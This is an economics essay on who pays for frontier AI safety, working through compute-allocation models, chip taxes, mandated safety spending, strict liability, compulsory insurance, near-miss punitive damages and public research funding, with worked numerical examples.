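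To predict how buyers and sellers will split a cost, economists look at how strongly each reacts to price. In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly *a* / (*a* + *b*) of a small tax on each unit sold, where *a* is the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up by 1%, and *b* is the percentage by which demand falls. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, buyers bear three quarters of the tax.

A developer with no spare chips can't supply more at any price, so *a* is close to zero and the developer pays the tax out of its profits. This may be the case now, since Anthropic reports that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. By contrast, a rule that takes chips away from customers leaves the developer with less to sell.

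### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a frontier developer should find the computing power for extra safety research. In his November 2026 preprint, the developer divides its chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It orders chips long in advance, so in the short run it can give safety research more of them only by using fewer for customers or capability research.

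The model covers a period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate programming and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving its share slows the research by 29%. Because total computing power keeps growing, the developer would finish only 4.1 months later.

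The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month that people use a system of a given ability, and part comes with each increase in ability, however slowly it happens. Safety research produces knowledge, *S*, that reduces both parts. The risk in any month is

(monthly risk at the current ability + risk per unit of progress × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

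Raising *S* by 0.69 halves all later risk. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn by studying the systems they have released. The other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator chooses the division of computing power that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the benefit they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in ability may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer. Customers' benefit rises with the square root of their computing power, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces their benefit by the full 11.5%, since √(35.2/45) is about 0.885. This cut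 raises safety's share to 14.8%.

Starting from that division, Gan compares two ways of giving safety slightly more computing power. Taking it from research cuts the risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But every percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days, and capability research doesn't free its chips until then. If those chips can serve customers, the delay postpones a jump in customers' share to 95%. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, customers' share rises only from 35.2% to 45%, so they lose little by waiting.

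When the period ends, customers' benefit rises by √(*c* / 0.352) − 1, where *c* is their share of computing power afterwards. If this rise is below 34.3%, taking computing power for extra safety work from capability research loses less benefit than taking it from customers, so research should give up some too. The break-even share is 0.352 × 1.343², or 63.5%. If customers will get more than that, less is lost by taking the computing power from them.

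| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Fixed shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Best fixed shares if freed chips can't serve customers | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

Early safety research protects against nearly all the risk still to come, and customers lose less because the models they give up are weaker. The best rule that doesn't cut capability research first puts more than a third of all computing power into safety, then returns to 5% halfway through the rise in ability. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it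 to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold doesn't change.

These inputs describe a scenario, and nobody has estimated them from data. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgements. He assumes that the danger ends with the period. In one version where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output himself.

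The conclusion that customers should pay is fragile. It reverses if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, because taking one percentage point from a large programme delays it little. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and safety work. OpenAI's research share in 2025 was only about half. The conclusion also reverses if the value of extra service to customers falls much faster than a square-root relationship implies, as the demand estimates Gan cites suggest. Most of his market evidence therefore supports slowing capability research, contrary to his baseline.

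Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show who loses money, but his demand estimates allow a rough calculation. They suggest that demand for language models falls by slightly more than 1%, say 1.1%, when the price rises by 1%. If every developer gave customers 22% less computing power, as in the table's second row, prices would rise by about 25% and revenue would fall by only 2%, so customers would bear almost the whole cost. If the rule covered only one developer, and its customers switched so easily that demand fell by 5% for each 1% rise in price, that developer could raise its price by only 5% and would lose 18% of its revenue. Its investors would then bear much more of the cost.

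### What each instrument makes developers do

A government rarely decides how a company divides its chips. It has less direct instruments, and each encourages a different response.

| Instrument | How a developer can lower its cost | What the instrument can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI chips or computing power | use less computing power, including for safety | dangerous systems that need few chips |
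| Required share of spending on safety | count more work as safety research | whether the work makes anything safer |
| Liability for harm | prevent harm it expects to pay for | damage beyond its assets |
| Compulsory insurance | meet the insurer's conditions | damage above the insured limit |
| Approval after a limited test | show that the test went well | harm that appears only at full scale |

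Jones ends his paper on AI safety spending by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't answer the question. If GPU sales were, hypothetically, $300 billion a year, a 1% tax would raise $3 billion.

A tax also changes how much computing power developers buy, which could make their systems safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer divides its computing power into an amount *X* spent on performance and an amount *Y* spent on safety. A developer's performance is *p* = *B* × *X*^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* = *A* × *Y*^α × *p*^(−θ). *A* and *B* are constants, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

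Suppose a tax makes developers halve both kinds of spending, and α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%, because less powerful systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of less powerful systems. In general, more expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so a government that relies on the tax to slow a dangerous race could make a disaster more likely. The case for the tax is stronger if the revenue pays for good research.

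A chip tax would also fall on a hospital that trains a model to read scans. Exempting small buyers would solve that problem. Exempting the computing power that developers use for safety work would avoid penalizing that work, but the tax office would then have to decide what counts as safety work.

### A required share for safety

The same difficulty affects rules that fix a share of spending. As Gan notes, Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on keeping superhuman AI under control, over four years. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, based on rough labels its staff gave to the work.

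A rule that requires a set share of research computing power to go to safety still lets the developer choose whether capability research or customers give it up. In Gan's scenario, research and safety together use 55% of the developer's computing power. If safety takes a third of that, capability research falls from 50% to 36.7%, and the developer finishes 1.8 months late. The developer could instead keep capability research at 50% and take the computing power from customers. Safety would then need 25% of all computing power to make up a third of the larger research budget, and customers' benefit would fall by about a quarter. A developer that fears its rivals would probably prefer the second option, so a legislature that wants capability research to give up the computing power has to write that into the rule.

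If developers must spend a required share of their money on safety research, some of the accounting is possible because cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Separating safety research from capability research is much harder, since the two overlap. The rule also rewards spending over results, because a developer that found a cheap way to make its models safe would still have to spend the required share. But officials can apply the rule without agreeing on how large the risk is, which they could not do with a tax on risk.

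### Developers who think the risk is small

Economists usually recommend making companies pay for the harm they do to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this fails when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose an AI product would earn its developer $10 billion, and society thinks it has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the product should stay off the market. But if the developer puts the chance at 2%, it expects to pay only $4 billion for the damage and releases the product.

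The government could charge the $20 billion in advance, using its own estimate. In this simple case, that would stop the release. But developers also decide how widely to test a product before releasing it, and an optimistic developer expects a test to show that the product is safe and profitable. Such a developer will test on too many people unless the tax corrects for its optimism. To set that correction, officials have to know what the developer believes, but if they ask, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism, because optimists owe more tax.

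Guerreiro and colleagues propose direct control instead. The regulator either allows a product's release or requires a test on a limited number of users before deciding whether to allow a wider release. Officials don't need to know what the developer believes. The developer gives up sales during the test, and most customers have to wait. Anthropic restricted its own Claude Mythos model in a similar way in April 2026, so the approach is practical for at least some products.

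The method is much better suited to fraud or bad advice than to a system that could escape during the test, because it assumes that a small release reveals something about a large one and that the developer can withdraw the product afterwards. In an earlier version of the work, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) combined compulsory tests with liability and found that this gives the best outcome even when a company's liability is limited, provided that tests are cheap.

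### Damage that no company could pay for

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which often knows its systems better than regulators do. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by the law professor Gabriel Weil, current American law usually requires victims to prove negligence. Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which the developer pays for the damage even if it took reasonable care.

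Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has. In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to keep the disaster from getting worse. At $14.2 million per statistical life, damages for the deaths alone would be $14.2 trillion. Suppose the developer and its insurers could pay $500 billion and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. The expected damage is $142 billion but the expected payment is only $5 billion, so the developer would reject a $10 billion precaution that removed the whole risk.

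Extinction would leave no victims to bring a lawsuit and no courts to hear it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, ordinary liability deters only the smaller part of that harm.

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay before anything goes wrong, and it can raise more money for victims than the developer has. An insurer may also inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026). But extinction through AI fails two of the standard conditions for insurability in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), because insurers cannot estimate how likely it is and the loss has no upper limit. *When Does Regulation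 by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers are already trying to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident of the same kind. Suppose one failure in 1,000 kills a million people, a loss valued at $14.2 trillion, and the other 999 each do $10 million of damage. If the developer could pay only $500 billion for the catastrophe, $13.7 trillion would be uncovered, or about $13.7 billion for each smaller accident. A court that added this sum to the ordinary damages for each smaller accident would make the developer face the full expected cost while it could still pay.

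Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such punitive awards would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. In the example they are about 1,400 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. Courts would also have to decide which accidents are closely related to catastrophe and estimate how closely, and their answers would vary widely. Trout suspects that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing accidents.

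The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural test case. A court could estimate the company's losses, but it would then have to decide how likely a similar failure was to kill millions of people, and experts disagree widely about that.

Weil accepts that the method fails if a danger gives no warning. He adds in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability can't sensibly make one developer pay for harm its rivals cause by racing to keep up with it. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages on how far preventing the small accident also prevents the large one. That is the right quantity to use, but also the hardest for a court to measure. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*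 (2024), Weil nevertheless rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists.

### The nuclear precedent

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear plant operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Their total liability is capped, and Congress decides how to compensate victims for damage above the cap. The public therefore bears part of the risk of the worst accidents, which in effect subsidizes nuclear power.

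In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with strict but capped liability that falls only on the developer. A cap makes insurance possible, and Trout points out that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. However, the government once charged nuclear plants for its protection according to their maximum power output, so the fee gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

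To avoid this mistake, Trout would charge AI developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The government would ask a panel of experts how likely various disasters were. Each expert would also predict the others' answers, and experts would earn a bonus if their own answers were more common than the panel had predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Developers would take part because they know their own systems, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

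Developers would pay the fee before any disaster, so it would work even for a danger that left nobody to sue. But it would hardly be insurance against extinction, since Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't pay either, and he also describes the fee as a tax on risk. The main difficulty is setting the amount. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the expected loss would be $4.8 billion. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be $483 billion, which no developer could pay. Serious experts disagree by at least a factor of 100, so whether anyone trained a large model could depend on who was on the panel.

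### The case for public money

A safety discovery can help every developer, including those that paid nothing for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Countries have the same reason to let others fund an international testing body. If a rule makes each developer do its own safety research, several could do the same work and keep the results secret. Governments could instead fund the research once and require the results to be published.

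Trout would let developers help choose the projects. For each project, the government would add up the square roots of the developers' contributions and square the sum to get the total funding. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the public, for a total of $16 million. Work that many developers find useful would therefore attract the most public money. The government would have to stop developers from backing one another's projects just to collect public money.

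The other argument for public payment is that it would reduce the disadvantage developers face when foreign rivals aren't bound by the same safety rules. If one country's developers must divert computing power from capability research to safety work while foreign developers don't, the foreign developers may catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that when safety and performance conflict strongly, narrowing the gap between developers encourages them to cut corners.

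Subsidies can also increase the risk of disaster. In the same model, a small subsidy can do this by intensifying the race, even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because that developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety, but few governments would want to create the monopoly this implies.

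Public money cannot immediately increase the supply of chips. While supply is fixed, a government that buys computing power for safety research pushes up the price and leaves less for other users, even though taxpayers pay the bill. Steady public demand could increase supply over several years.

Public money is easiest to defend for methods and tests that any developer could use, and hardest for repairs to one company's product. A developer that knows taxpayers will pay for repairs has less reason to build a safe product. Each developer should also pay for the tests and security that its own models need, even if it passes much of the cost on to customers. Publishing findings from publicly funded work would help foreign rivals too, which is usually desirable because their accidents could cross borders. The exception is a discovery that also makes AI more powerful, so officials would have to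 check for that before publishing.
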